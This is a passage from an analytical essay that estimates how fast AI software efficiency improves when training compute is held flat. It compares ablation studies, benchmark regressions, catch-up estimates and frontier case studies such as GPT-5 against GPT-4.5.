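| 155× | 10^18 FLOP | 2017–2025 | 1.9× |
| 155× | 10^18 FLOP | 2012–2023 | 1.58× |
| 2.85× | 10^18 FLOP | 2019–2023 | 1.3× |

Forethought spreads both the 21,400× and the 155× over 2017 to 2025, which gives doubling times of about 7 and 13 months. The 2025 paper uses those years for the 21,400×, but *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* (Gundlach, 2026) assigns the 155× to 2012 through 2023, which lowers the yearly rate to 1.58× and lengthens the doubling time to about 18 months. The paper's 2.23× a year comes from a different total, 6,930×, and isn't a rate at fixed compute because it follows the frontier as its compute grows.

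The choice of period matters so much because most of the progress came from one event, the switch from LSTMs to Transformers. LSTMs were available in 2012 and still led in 2017, so an earlier start year adds years to the average but hardly any progress. Gundlach estimates a gain of only 2.85×, or 1.3× a year, between 2019 and 2023, after the switch. That leaves about 54× for the earlier years, mainly from the Transformer, which is nearly four fifths of the 155× total in log terms. A forecaster who applies 1.58× a year to the future is assuming that advances comparable to the Transformer will continue at the same average rate.

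The 155× figure is itself uncertain. The 2025 paper's discussion gives a gain of only 20× at 10^18 FLOP, which is hard to reconcile with the 26× gap that the researchers measured in smaller runs. The paper's estimate also differs from that of Ho and colleagues by more than its comparison suggests. It compares 6,930× over eleven years with 22,000×, a difference of about 3×, but the 22,000× covers only nine years. Over eleven years, yearly rates of 2.23× and 2.83× would produce total gains that differ by a factor of about 13.

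10^18 FLOP is also a poor stand-in for flat compute because a developer whose compute stopped growing today would still train at a far larger scale, where it would get the full gain from a new scale-dependent method as soon as it adopted it. The 2.85× roughly matches the paper's own figures for 10^18 FLOP when combined: 1.33× from small improvements, 2× from mixture-of-experts and almost nothing from the Chinchilla correction. At 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, the correction gives 3.7×, which raises the total gain after the Transformer to about 9.6×, or 1.76× a year over the same four years.

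Much of this larger figure comes from correcting a mistake that researchers published in 2020, so that part of the gain can't be repeated. Gundlach also notes that developers before the correction may have trained their models even less efficiently than the Kaplan rule implies. Four years is a short period to average over when one or two lucky finds make up most of the gain.

### A check from competitive training

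The NanoGPT speedrun is a public contest to train a 124-million-parameter model, about the size of the smallest GPT-2, to a fixed loss as fast as possible. Every contestant uses the same data and eight H100 chips, and the organizers publish every record. Gundlach estimates that the accumulated records cut the FLOP needed to reach that loss about 30-fold. If the baseline counts as 2019 technology and the latest record as 2026 technology, efficiency improved 1.61× a year.

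The contest began only in 2024, so that rate depends on assuming that the baseline represents GPT-2-era practice. Progress during the contest itself was far faster, but contestants could draw on years of published ideas at the start, and they tuned their methods to one small task. Keller Jordan, who founded the speedrun, has said that some of the tricks probably won't work in larger models. A medium-sized version of the contest shows similar gains, but it is also tiny by current standards.

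For 2019 to 2023, the speedrun's rate implies 6.77×, more than double the 2.85× in the ablation paper. Gundlach attributes the gap partly to the contest overstating progress and partly to the paper missing some innovations. The second possibility matters because the paper's low rate after 2019 covers only the methods on its list.

In the speedrun, making chips work more efficiently sped up training by only about 1.1× between 2024 and 2026. Nearly all the rest of the time saved came from doing fewer operations. But the contest's baseline already used well-optimized software. Gundlach estimates from the cost of reproducing the largest GPT-2 model in 2024 that chip efficiency improvements had contributed a factor of about 2.25 since 2019, with a wide margin of error.

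### Separating methods from data

A 2026 experiment measured methods and data together. For each year from 2019 to 2025, the experimenters chose a published model recipe and a public dataset. The recipes ranged from GPT-2's to that of OLMo 2, a fully open model. They trained all 49 combinations of recipe and dataset with 3.16 × 10^18 FLOP, and used budgets from 10^17 to 10^19 FLOP to see how scores rose with compute. Loss is a poor way to compare models trained on different text, so they used scores on ten fairly easy tests, most of them multiple-choice.

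At 10^19 FLOP, six years of better recipes gave a 3.7× gain, or 1.24× a year, and six years of better datasets gave 12×, or 1.51× a year. Switching both from their 2019 to their 2025 versions gave 1.57× a year.

As in the ablations, multiplying the separate gains overestimates the joint one. Multiplying 3.7 by 12 gives 44×, but the joint rate of 1.57× a year gives only about 15× over six years. The experimenters call recipe and dataset improvements mostly independent because adding their effects explains 88% of the variation in test scores, but effects that add up in test points need not multiply as savings in compute. The joint rate is the better guide to the yearly gain, although its error range of 1.49× to 1.65× leaves out some of the uncertainty from imperfect tuning.

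The size of the data gain also depends on the tests. Models trained on the Pile, which includes scientific papers, computer code and legal opinions, did worse than models trained on the much smaller 2019 dataset of web pages linked from Reddit. The tests mostly measure knowledge of ordinary English prose, so the Pile's variety did little to raise scores. Programming tests would probably rank the datasets differently.

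Comparisons of larger models give weaker evidence that data matters. Alibaba's Qwen3 models have almost the same architecture as Meta's older Llama 2 but perform far better. Alibaba trained them on more text, including a lot of synthetic mathematics and code aimed at the skills that benchmarks measure. This comparison doesn't separate the effect of data from that of compute, and training on text written by stronger models can amount to distillation. The datasets in the grid are mostly selections from the same large archive of web pages, so their gains are easier to interpret, but the grid leaves out expert-written material and synthetic data.

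The measured data gains are likely to shrink in large models. Poor documents take up some of a small model's limited capacity, whereas a large model can absorb a mixture of good and bad text. Nesov noted that strict filtering can also leave a large model short of text. Developers make the shortage worse by training today's models on up to 100 times more text per parameter than Chinchilla's rule recommends, so that a smaller model, which is cheaper to serve, performs well enough. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, a paper Forethought cites, claims that with enough compute it is best not to filter at all.

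The evidence is mixed, though. In results published with FineWeb, a large filtered web dataset, Gundlach sees the savings start large, level off and then grow again as training continues. Gundlach also suspects much "data progress" since GPT-2 came from using data better, for instance by collecting enough text to avoid repetition. Including such changes raises the speedrun's rate from about 1.6× to 2.2× a year. But a developer can gain from eliminating needless repetition only once, and the supply of unused web pages is finite.

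### Do the experiments miss large gains?

Sanderson and colleagues sorted improvements into compute-independent ones, which help at all sizes, and compute-dependent ones, whose main benefits appear only in large runs. They tested examples of both in small GPT-style models of two sizes. The compute-independent methods together produced a gain of up to 3.5×. The compute-dependent methods made the smaller model worse and produced roughly no net gain in the larger one.

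The experiment doesn't follow a timeline, but the 3.5× spread over six years would be 1.2× a year. More important, researchers who rely on small tests could reject a method that would have helped a large model. Gundlach and colleagues draw the same conclusion from the Transformer, whose early 6× advantage gave little indication of how much it would later help. Besides being unable to measure what is possible at the frontier, small experiments are therefore likely to underestimate it.

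Estimates disagree most clearly about the gain from mixture-of-experts designs, which let a developer enlarge a model without using more compute per piece of text. Gundlach and colleagues assigned them a constant 2× gain. Sanderson and colleagues estimated about 7× and classified the gain as compute-dependent. Forethought cites two studies, one that found a gain of 7× at 10^22 FLOP and another that found 20× at 10^20 FLOP. Both studies found that the gain rises with compute, but their estimates of its size differ so much that the 20× figure comes from the run with less compute.

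A commenter on *On the Origins of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, an online summary of the 2025 paper, suggested a reason for the low 2× figure. In the commenter's view, a mixture-of-experts model works best with a different balance of model size and training text than an ordinary Transformer, so studies that don't optimize this balance for each model at equal compute miss part of the gain.

Using 7× instead of 2× in the calculation for 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP raises the total gain between 2019 and 2023 from 9.6× to about 34×, and the yearly rate from 1.76× to 2.4×. The higher rate would be close to Ho and colleagues' estimate, and the whole gain would be available without any growth in compute. But it would again come from two large changes that leading developers can't adopt a second time.

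### Byrnes's accounting since 2018

In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Byrnes uses the ablation results to estimate that the core training method has improved by less than 10× since 2018, or about 30% a year, excluding the Transformer and the Chinchilla correction. The estimate allows 2× to 3× for mixture-of-experts, less than 1.5× for the smaller components that Gundlach and colleagues tested, and another 2× for methods they did not test. It also excludes better data, reinforcement learning and methods that let models handle long documents. Byrnes considers the long-document methods very important but has no number for them.

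As a check, Byrnes looked at nanochat, a small open-source project by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy. Nanochat matches GPT-2's performance on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests for about $73, while training GPT-2 cost roughly $43,000 seven years earlier. Byrnes splits the 600-fold saving into 6× from cheaper hardware, 5× from better learning methods, 2.5× from hardware-specific tuning and 8× from better data.

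Only the methods and data would count as software gains under a fixed number of operations. Together they account for a 40× gain, or 1.7× a year, and the methods alone account for about 1.26× a year. Byrnes offers this split as one plausible breakdown and did not measure the factors separately. The 30% estimate is therefore consistent with the total cost reduction, but the split doesn't confirm it.

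A commenter on the essay thought the estimate was much too low and listed more than a dozen techniques used by DeepSeek and the Chinese developer Moonshot that the ablations had not covered, including an optimizer called Muon that alone might be worth 2×. One of the paper's researchers replied that the study covers only the period up to mid-2023 and that many of the techniques came later. This defends the paper but doesn't settle whether progress has been faster since 2023.

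The commenter also gave an example of a 10× gain made without distillation. Gopher, a 2021 DeepMind model, reaches the same score on a test of everyday reasoning as two 2023 model families, Cerebras-GPT and Pythia, with about a tenth of the compute. It does so even though DeepMind trained it under the less efficient Kaplan rule. Byrnes answered that data could explain the difference, since Gopher's developers had about 20 times as much text from books.

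The older model is the better one, so the example is little evidence about yearly progress, but it does show that developers in the same period can differ tenfold for reasons that aren't in their papers. The experiments above use published recipes and public datasets, so they can't measure private advances. If leading companies' secret methods have improved faster than public methods, the measured rates are too low for the frontier. A roughly constant secret advantage would make the best models better without changing their yearly rate of improvement.

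### Scale dependence could lower or raise the forecast

If much of the past efficiency gain came from running the same methods at larger scale, progress at fixed compute was slower than the headline numbers suggest and will probably stay slower. That would be a reason to lower the forecast. A legal cap on the size of training runs would then hold back capabilities for longer than a 3× yearly gain implies.

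Forethought points out that scale dependence also makes past progress a less reliable guide to progress after a freeze. Each increase in compute may make new methods worthwhile, and researchers have had little time to explore the ones that suit today's largest runs. If developers stopped scaling at a much larger size, they might find many improvements that were not worthwhile at the sizes where past progress took place. A freeze at 10^32 FLOP could therefore allow faster software progress than a freeze at 10^27 FLOP.

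The case for lowering the forecast has more evidence, because researchers have measured how the Transformer's advantage changes with size, while nobody has measured how many improvements remain undiscovered at the frontier. But the higher rates calculated for 10^22 FLOP suggest that Forethought's concern has some empirical support. Reinforcement learning adds to the uncertainty because it has produced much of the recent improvement in reasoning and programming, and none of these experiments include it. Forethought expects the benefits of reinforcement learning to grow with scale but found no study measuring this.

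### Remaining shares

The experimental rates cluster near 1.6×, but they measure different gains. The 1.58× rate includes the gain from the Transformer but not from better data, while the grid's 1.57× rate includes better data but only covers progress after the Transformer. Their agreement is mostly a coincidence and should not add much confidence in either number.

The table compares each rate with the 3× a year that Ho and colleagues found for pre-training. The studies do not report the shares or the two rates at 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, which are calculated from their published figures. The calculations assume that each measured rate applies at the frontier. This assumption is weakest for the 2.23× rate, because part of that rate came from growing compute.

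| Basis for the yearly gain | Yearly gain | Remaining share against 3× a year |
|---|---|---|
| Methods after the Transformer, at 10^18 FLOP; close to Byrnes's estimate | 1.3× | 24% |
| Recipes and datasets together, 2019–2025, at up to 10^19 FLOP | 1.57× | 41% |
| Methods after the Transformer, at 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP | 1.76× | 51% |
| Gundlach and colleagues, 2012–2023, with compute growing | 2.23× | 73% |
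| Methods after the Transformer, at 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, with mixture-of-experts worth 7× | 2.4× | 80% |

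## Statistical studies of released models

Data on released models covers much that small experiments leave out, including post-training and runs near the frontier. Researchers can collect each model's release date, benchmark scores and at least a rough estimate of its training compute. But newer models tend to use both more compute and better methods, and nobody varied the two separately, so researchers have to infer from the pattern of scores how much each contributed. Many developers also don't say whether they used distillation.

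Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues estimated the 3× yearly rate from 231 language models. Epoch AI's summary gives a 95% range of 5 to 14 months for the halving time, or 1.8× to 5.3× a year. It attributes 60% to 95% of the improvement in performance to larger amounts of compute and data. The summary lists the overlap between growing compute and improving methods as a limitation. Much of the 3× probably depended on growing scale, so the rate is mainly a historical comparison. Later studies use benchmark scores, which also reflect post-training.

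### Separating compute from shared progress

Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, analyzed 809 models released between late 2022 and March 2025. They used scores on MMLU-Pro, a hard multiple-choice test of academic knowledge, and fitted this equation:

log-odds of score = constant + 0.79 × log10(compute) + period effect + developer effect + model effect

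The log-odds of a score are the natural logarithm of the ratio of the score to its distance from 100%. A score of 50% has log-odds of 0, and a score of 73% has log-odds of 1. Each tenfold increase in compute adds 0.79 to the log-odds, but the gain in percentage points shrinks as scores approach 0% or 100%.

The period effect is the average gain at equal compute that all developers share. The developer effect is one company's lasting advantage at equal compute, which might come from better data, engineering or teacher models. The model effect is whatever remains.

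Between the first period (October 2022 to September 2023) and the last (July 2024 to March 2025), the period effect rose by 0.69. Dividing by 0.79 converts this into orders of magnitude of compute:

10^(0.69 / 0.79) ≈ 7.5

Shared progress therefore had the same effect as a 7.5-fold increase in compute. The midpoints of the two periods are 19.5 months apart, so the yearly rate is about 3.5×.

The shared gain behind this average was uneven, with all of the measured gain coming before the middle of 2024. The effect was already 0.70 in the middle period, from October 2023 to June 2024. The standard errors are large enough that a moderate later gain could have gone undetected, but projecting 3.5× a year forward extends a trend that doesn't appear in the last two periods. The estimate also depends on the sample, since the shared gain is only 2.2× among major developers but 51× among the larger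 half of those developers' models.

### What flat compute would have done to the frontier

The same equation gives a counterfactual for the best models. Meta's Llama 2 70B had the top score in the dataset in the first period, with 30.2% after a correction for guessing. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had the top score in the last period, with 84.6%. By the study's estimates, GPT-4.5 used about 5,000 times as much training compute as Llama 2 70B.

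| Source of the change | Change in log-odds |
|---|---|
| 5,000× more compute | +2.9 |
| Shared progress, worth 7.5× | +0.7 |
| Developer effects | +0.3 |
| Model effects | −1.3 |
| Total, after rounding | +2.5 |

The larger run alone would have raised the score from 30% to about 89%. Shared progress alone would have raised it to about 46%, and the developer effect would have brought it to 54%. On these figures, shared progress made up only a fifth of the combined contribution of compute and shared progress.

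Mertens and colleagues also calculated the share of each top score that the equation attributes to compute, which rose from 77% to 88%. MIT FutureTech's *3 Questions* (2026), an article from the researchers' own group, gives the finding as 80% to 90% of frontier performance. These percentages describe a score at one moment, so they don't show what fraction of yearly progress would be lost if compute stopped growing.

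The 5,000-fold increase probably overstates how fast the frontier run grew. Llama 2 70B was not the best model of its period; OpenAI had already released GPT-4 in March 2023. The GPT-4.5 figure of about 4 × 10^27 FLOP is an outside estimate, since OpenAI has not disclosed the number, and is about forty times the 10^26 FLOP usually given for the largest runs. If GPT-4.5 used 10^26 FLOP and the coefficients stayed the same, compute would have added 1.7 to the log-odds instead of 2.9. The puzzling −1.3 for model effects would almost disappear, so an inflated compute estimate may have caused it.

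Epoch AI's trend for the leading language models is about fivefold growth in training compute a year, or only 14× over nineteen and a half months. That growth adds 0.90 in log-odds, compared with 0.69 from shared progress. Software would then account for about 44% of the combined gain, close to the 42% in the earlier worked example. Flat compute would have removed somewhat more than half of the progress at the frontier, instead of four fifths.

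The frontier result also calls for caution because the regression can't establish whether private methods help the companies that matter most for the frontier. The estimated developer effects for OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI correspond to 9 to 13 times the efficiency of small developers, but the errors are nearly as large as the effects. The regression does find clear advantages for some other developers.

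The researchers also left out ten reasoning models, including OpenAI's o1, because they lacked data on the compute these models use while answering. When they added the models back, frontier progress appeared to depend less on scale. The omission is large, judging by Epoch AI's capabilities index, which combines many benchmarks. Since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, the frontier on this index has risen by 14 points a year, but by only 6 points a year among models without reasoning. Some of the difference comes from extra reinforcement learning and longer answers, both of which use compute, so it isn't all an efficiency gain.

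### Matching a low score with less compute

Mertens and colleagues found much faster progress when they tracked the smallest training run that reached 15% on MMLU-Pro. Among major developers, the compute required fell 50-fold, from 10^23.1 FLOP for Google's Flan-UL2 to 10^21.4 FLOP for Nvidia's Minitron 4B. When they included small developers, it fell about 8,000-fold.

The 50-fold fall is a catch-up gain. Nvidia made Minitron 4B by cutting down a larger model and training the result to imitate the original, so the count omits most of the compute used to produce it. In the regression, shared progress added 0.7 to the log-odds and developer effects added 0.8, together offsetting the 1.4 lost through lower compute.

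If all of the shared gain reached the frontier, the remaining share would be log 7.5 / log 50, or 52%. The true figure for these methods could be lower, because most of the 809 models are open-weight and far from the frontier, and any benefit they all got from learning from stronger models counts as shared progress.

Tracking the smallest training run that reaches a given score also tends to select unusual models. Even after accounting for release period and developer, models at the 90th percentile of efficiency were 41 times as compute-efficient as those at the 10th. Some of this spread comes from specialization and some probably from errors in the compute estimates, and both will affect a trend drawn through the record holders.

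### Scher's efficiency frontier

Aaron Scher drew such trends at many levels of capability in MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025). MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is a nonprofit that studies risks from advanced AI. Scher combined Epoch AI's compute estimates with the Intelligence Index from the testing company Artificial Analysis, which then averaged ten benchmarks.

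For each score threshold, such as 20 points, Scher started with the first model to reach it, then added each later model that reached it with less training compute than any before. Scher fitted a line through these models, with compute on a logarithmic scale, and used its slope to estimate how fast the required compute fell. At 20 points, the models date from March 2023 (GPT-4) to July 2025, and the compute required falls by a factor of 8.6 a year.

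The slopes at other thresholds ranged from 2.1× to about 30,000× a year, with a median of 16×. Scher calculated a weighted average in log terms, using weights chosen by judgment, and rounded the result from 57× to 60×. Removing the threshold at 45 points lowers the weighted average to about 25× but hardly changes the median.

As a check, Scher compared two Alibaba models. Qwen3-30B-A3B, released about seven and a half months after Qwen2.5-72B, performed better with about an eleventh of the training compute. This confirms that developers can match an older model with far less training compute. But Alibaba trained the newer model partly by distillation from larger Qwen3 models, so the comparison does not show that an eleventh of the compute would have sufficed if no larger model had existed. The newer model also needed about seven times as much output text to complete the index, so it may not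 take less compute to use.

Scher kept distilled models in the data because people who want to match an existing model can use that model's outputs. Scher also warned that the estimate does not measure progress at the frontier.

### Shah's objections and the forecasts

Rohin Shah, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, first objected that the result depended largely on two inefficient models. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B and xAI's Grok 3 used a lot of compute for their performance, so later developers could match them with less compute without making much new progress. Shah wanted separate estimates for catching up with models like these and for catching up with GPT, Claude or Gemini.

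Scher reran the analysis without the two models. The median stayed at 16× and the weighted average fell from 57× to 44×. Shah accepted that the original claim was wrong, but still thought the weighted average had changed a lot for the removal of two models, and preferred the median.

They did not fully resolve a second objection, about how widely the slopes varied. Adding models with less certain compute estimates produced slopes in the billions or higher, while using only the most certain estimates produced one as low as 1.15×. Shah took this as evidence that the method was unreliable. Scher agreed that no single slope deserved much confidence, and pointed to the wide range around the overall estimate of 20×. Both thought catch-up was well above 3× a year.

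Shah also argued that the method overstates even catch-up. Developers may tune newer models more closely to benchmarks, and more test questions may have leaked into their training data. Newer models are also more likely to reason at length, which moves some of the compute from training to use. Scher accepted the first two points but responded to the third that the cost of running a model is usually small compared with the value or danger of what it can do. Shah replied that this cost matters for the economically useful tasks models perform today.

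The reasoning objection is stronger for a flat-compute forecast. If a developer holds training compute fixed but lets its model think ten times longer, total compute grows. Better scores may then reflect a real gain in what the best system can do, but the forecaster has to say that only training compute was flat.

DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, released on September 29, 2025, scored 65.9 on the index after an estimated 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP of training. Scher predicted how little compute a model would need to score 65 a year later, and Shah responded with a similar prediction.

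| Forecaster | Central forecast for the smallest run | Implied one-year fall | 80% range for the fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher | 1.9 × 10^23 FLOP | 20× | 2× to 200× |
| Shah | 3 × 10^23 FLOP | 13× | 4× to 63× |

The forecasts fell due on September 29, 2026, but neither forecaster appears to have published a result. Many newer models are clearly more capable than DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp. Epoch AI's *DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp*, a page from its model database, lists the model's score as 144 on its own index, where the best score is 173. The model ranked 10th among tracked models at release and has since fallen to 100th. To settle the forecasts, someone would also need to know how much compute the smallest of the newer models used and how they score on the 2025 version of the Artificial Analysis index. The forecast ranges overlap so much that most plausible outcomes would fit both forecasts.

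### Putting benchmarks on one scale

A benchmark stops distinguishing between models once they score near 100%. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) combined 1,324 scores from 179 models and 38 benchmarks into one capability scale. They assumed that a model's score on a benchmark depends on the gap between the model's capability and the benchmark's difficulty, and estimated both together. On this scale, GPT-4 scores 1.60 and GPT-5 scores 2.65, and the frontier rises by about 0.55 units a year.

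To separate methods from compute, they used the model

C = k × ln(F) + b

where C is capability, F is training compute, k is the capability gained from more compute and b is the quality of the methods. They first estimated k within three families of Meta's Llama models. Models in one family share a training recipe, so differences between them mostly reflect compute. The average k was 0.168, which means that ten times more compute adds about 0.39 units of capability.

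With k fixed, they calculated b for the other models and measured how it changed among frontier models that they did not classify as distilled. It rose by about 0.30 a year. Converting this to compute gives:

e^(0.297 / 0.168) ≈ 6

So methods improved about 6× a year at the capability frontier, although data from the three Llama families together are consistent with anything from 1× to 50×. This estimate is closer to a frontier-advancing rate than the others from released models, because it is based on leading models and is meant to exclude distillation. It may not exclude distillation fully, because developers often keep training methods secret and may have trained some leading models partly on other models' outputs.

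In an appendix to the 2025 paper, Ho and colleagues matched new models with older ones of similar capability, much as Scher did, and found a median efficiency gain of about 10× a year, with results from 2× to 400×. They also ran a regression of capability on compute and release date, which gave about 20× a year. Release date and compute rise together, so the regression, like the 2024 study, can't easily separate their effects. If it attributes too little of the improvement to compute, the estimate of k will be too low and the estimated efficiency gain too high.

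Scher criticized the 6× estimate for using only twelve Llama models to find k, when direct matching can use many more. The small sample does make the estimate less precise, but direct matching includes distilled models, so the extra data mostly measures catch-up.

For a flat-compute forecast, the yearly rise in b is more useful than the compute multiplier. The Llama 2 family gives a rise of 0.26 and a multiplier of 4×, while the Llama 3.1 family gives 0.40 and 20×. The second rise is about 50% larger than the first, but the second multiplier is five times as large because k appears in the exponent. A forecaster can also use the rise directly to estimate how much better the best model will be next year at the same compute.

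A rise of 0.30 units a year is about 54% of the frontier's yearly rise of 0.55. The other 0.25 corresponds to compute growing about 4.5× a year, which agrees well with the historical trend. The researchers also related their scale to METR's time horizon, which is how long a software task takes a skilled human when a model completes it with 50% success. By that relation, progress of 0.55 units a year doubles the time horizon about every four months, and progress of 0.30 units a year doubles it every seven and a half months.

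They also made a more direct comparison, between models that had once been at the frontier and later models trained with roughly the same amount of compute. The best later models improved on the earlier ones by a median of 0.4 units a year, with individual results ranging from 0.1 to 1.6. The median is higher than 0.30, as expected if some later models benefited from larger ones that already existed. At the largest amounts of training compute, around 4 × 10^26 FLOP, the improvement was 1.2 units a year, but this result came from only three models.

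The pace may have changed since reasoning models arrived. In the same data, frontier progress almost doubled after April 2024, from 0.35 to 0.69 units a year, although the test that located this change often detects changes in simulated data that contain none. If compute still contributed 0.25 units a year, everything else contributed 0.44. The extra progress could include gains from more reinforcement learning compute as well as from better methods, and the two can't be separated with these data.

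More recent scores show that the faster pace continued. OpenAI's o3 scored 147 on Epoch AI's index in April 2025, and Epoch AI's *AI software progress* puts GPT-6 Astra at 166 in September 2026, a rise of about 13 points a year. No study discussed here covers these newer models or estimates how much of the rise came from compute.

### Scores attainable at fixed compute

In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) asked what score a developer could expect from a very good model with a given amount of pre-training compute, and whether that score rose over time. For each of six benchmarks, they fitted a curve that 98% of models at each level of compute should fall below. This curve is more stable than the score of the single best model, which might have seen the test questions in training.

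The researchers fitted the curve to models from one period and tested it on those from the next. If the attainable score had not changed, about 2% of the newer models should have scored above the old curve. On four of the six benchmarks, which test knowledge and reasoning, the actual share was within two percentage points of that. On competition mathematics, the newer models clearly exceeded the old curve, and instruction following showed a smaller early shift.

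Most of these tests looked only about three months ahead. If efficiency triples each year, three months of progress are equivalent to only 1.3× more compute, which would be easy to miss. In a more informative later check, the researchers evaluated another 2,400 open-weight models, released up to March 2026, and found that the old curves still held for every benchmark except mathematics. If efficiency on the other benchmarks had kept tripling each year, models released a year later should have matched the old scores with a third of the compute.

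The result agrees with the regression by Mertens and colleagues, who found no shared gain on MMLU-Pro between the middle and last periods. The two studies are not independent, because both used data from the same public leaderboard. Together they are still evidence that, at equal pre-training compute, ordinary open-weight models improved slowly on knowledge tests after early 2024.

The sample is less suitable for judging new pre-training methods. Nearly 200 of the models in the last leaderboard period were versions of Llama 3 8B, a model from April 2024. Developers had changed only the post-training, so these versions could not show any advance in pre-training. Most of the newer models were also small. A frontier company might have found improvements that the open-weight developers did not have.

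Holding model size fixed also does not hold compute fixed, because developers could train later models of the same size on much more text. Zhang and colleagues estimated that the attainable MMLU-Pro score of a 13-billion-parameter model rose from 15% to 52% over the period the dataset covers. Comparing models by size alone would therefore attribute some of the gains from extra compute to better methods.

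In mathematics, attainable scores rose mainly among models with the most pre-training compute and hardly at all among those with less. This is encouraging for a developer whose largest run has stopped growing, because the new methods worked best at large sizes. But the curves include only pre-training compute, so a company that spent ten times as much on reinforcement learning would appear to score better at the same compute.

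### Which estimates suit a flat-compute projection

A flat-compute projection can use only the gains that would still reach the leader.

| Estimate | Yearly gain | Use for the frontier at flat compute |
|---|---|---|
| Scher, record holders at each score | 16× median, 57× weighted | Unsuitable; measures catch-up and includes distilled models |
| Ho and colleagues (2025), direct matching | 10× | Unsuitable for the same reason |
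| Ho and colleagues (2025), regression on date | 20× | Unsuitable; separates compute from time poorly |
| Ho and colleagues (2025), frontier models | 6× | Suitable as a high estimate; may include some post-training compute |
| Mertens and colleagues, shared progress | 3.5× | Usable with caution; an average over mostly small models, without reasoning |
| Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) | 3× | Historical comparison only; pre-training over 2012–2023 |

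The 50-fold and 8,000-fold falls at low scores are also unsuitable estimates. So are the large differences between developers, because a company that stays ten times as efficient as its rivals has a better model but doesn't improve any faster.

The 6× estimate gives a remaining share of 65% against Scher's median of 16×, and the 3.5× estimate gives 45%. Against the weighted 57×, the shares fall to 44% and 31%. The frontier estimates are the same in both comparisons, so a forecaster who starts from a higher catch-up rate has to remove more of it. Applying a standard discount of one half, for example, would give very different forecasts depending on which catch-up rate the forecaster started from.

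The two usable rates estimate overlapping gains, so they should not be multiplied. Their geometric mean is about 4.6× a year, but the evidence doesn't justify much confidence in a middle value. An estimate from time horizons is also about 3.5×. The tests of attainable scores suggest almost no recent gain on knowledge and a substantial one in mathematics.

How much of the 6× would remain also depends on which compute stops growing. Developers expanded reinforcement learning quickly during the years these studies cover, and most public compute figures cover mainly pre-training. If a cap froze only the pre-training run, a company could keep improving its models by expanding the later stages of training. If it froze the whole training budget, any part of the 6× that came from expanding reinforcement learning would stop.

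## Frontier models that improved without a larger training run

In August 2025, OpenAI released GPT-5, which outperformed the five-month-old GPT-4.5 despite probably using less training compute. Cases like this come closest to a natural experiment on flat compute, because the best models kept improving while their final training runs grew little or not at all. But OpenAI's spending on research compute nearly doubled over the same period, so GPT-5 shows what can happen when only the final training run stops growing.

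### GPT-5 and GPT-4.5

Until GPT-5, OpenAI used about 100 times more training compute for each new generation of GPT. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) argues that GPT-5 broke this pattern. OpenAI has not published the training compute of either model. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5 took about 6.6 × 10^25 FLOP, with a range from 2 × 10^25 to 2 × 10^26. It gives only a rough cost for GPT-4.5, slightly below the roughly $500 million that xAI spent on Grok 4, which took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. If compute was roughly proportional to cost, GPT-4.5 used several times as much compute as GPT-5.

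GPT-5 scores 150 on Epoch AI's capabilities index, GPT-4.5 scores 137, and the original GPT-4 scores 126. The 13-point gain from GPT-4.5 to GPT-5 is slightly larger than the 11-point gain from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5.

Epoch AI attributes the improvement to post-training. Until September 2024, developers typically used about 100 times more compute for pre-training than for post-training. Reasoning methods introduced around that time let developers reach the same performance with about a tenth of the pre-training compute. In Epoch AI's illustration, a company that had spent $200 million on pre-training and $2 million on post-training could get an equally good model by spending $20 million on pre-training and the same $2 million on post-training. The tenfold reduction is a rough estimate from limited data, and it varies with the benchmark.

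Comparing GPT-5 with GPT-4.5 overstates how far GPT-5 advanced the frontier, though, because GPT-4.5 was not the best model when it came out. OpenAI's reasoning model o1 had scored 142 two months earlier, and o3-pro scored 149 in June 2025. GPT-5 beat o3-pro by about one point, which is within the margin of error. The 13 points therefore measure what several rounds of reasoning training added to a smaller pre-training run, and earlier models had already achieved most of that gain.

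OpenAI could in principle have applied the new methods to GPT-4.5, but Epoch AI thinks the company lacked the time, the compute for experiments and the problems to train on to do this well, while competition was pressing it to release something better. OpenAI was also short of chips. In Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, Josh You of Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had around 500,000 GPUs at the start of 2025, and that a run of 10^27 FLOP would have used about half of them for three months. The decision to train a smaller model therefore shows that post-training was a better use of scarce compute at the time, not that larger runs had stopped helping.

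### How reasoning training raises capability

In this kind of reinforcement learning, a pre-trained model makes many attempts at problems with checkable answers, and training makes the successful patterns of reasoning more likely. The model's size doesn't change.

The training teaches the model to reason better in the same number of words and to make good use of much longer reasoning. The Oxford researcher Toby Ord, in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, separates these two effects by comparing Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.6 with Sonnet 3.7, a reasoning model that Anthropic probably built from it. At the same length of reasoning, Sonnet 3.7 was only slightly better. Most of its gain came from being able to use about 30 times as much reasoning.

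Reinforcement learning added only about 1% to the training compute of the first reasoning models, according to Ord, but thinking 30 times longer multiplies the compute used for every answer by 30. A forecaster who counts only training compute would therefore see a large improvement from almost no additional compute.

DeepSeek published enough about its models for others to estimate their training compute. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek-V3 took 3.4 × 10^24 FLOP to train, and that DeepSeek-R1, which adds reasoning training to the same base, took 4.0 × 10^24, or 18% more. The time horizon rose from 18 minutes for V3 to 27 for R1. The error ranges overlap widely, and neither model was at the frontier, but the change is in the expected direction.

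### Two and a half years of small increases

GPT-5 was part of a longer pattern. Epoch AI notes that in the two and a half years after GPT-4, most of the best models used less than three times GPT-4's training compute. Over the same period, the compute used in the largest training runs grew about fivefold a year, but the resulting models, such as Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth, often weren't the best.

Four models that each had the longest time horizon in Epoch AI's data when they were released, and for which Epoch AI has estimated training compute, show how far capability rose:

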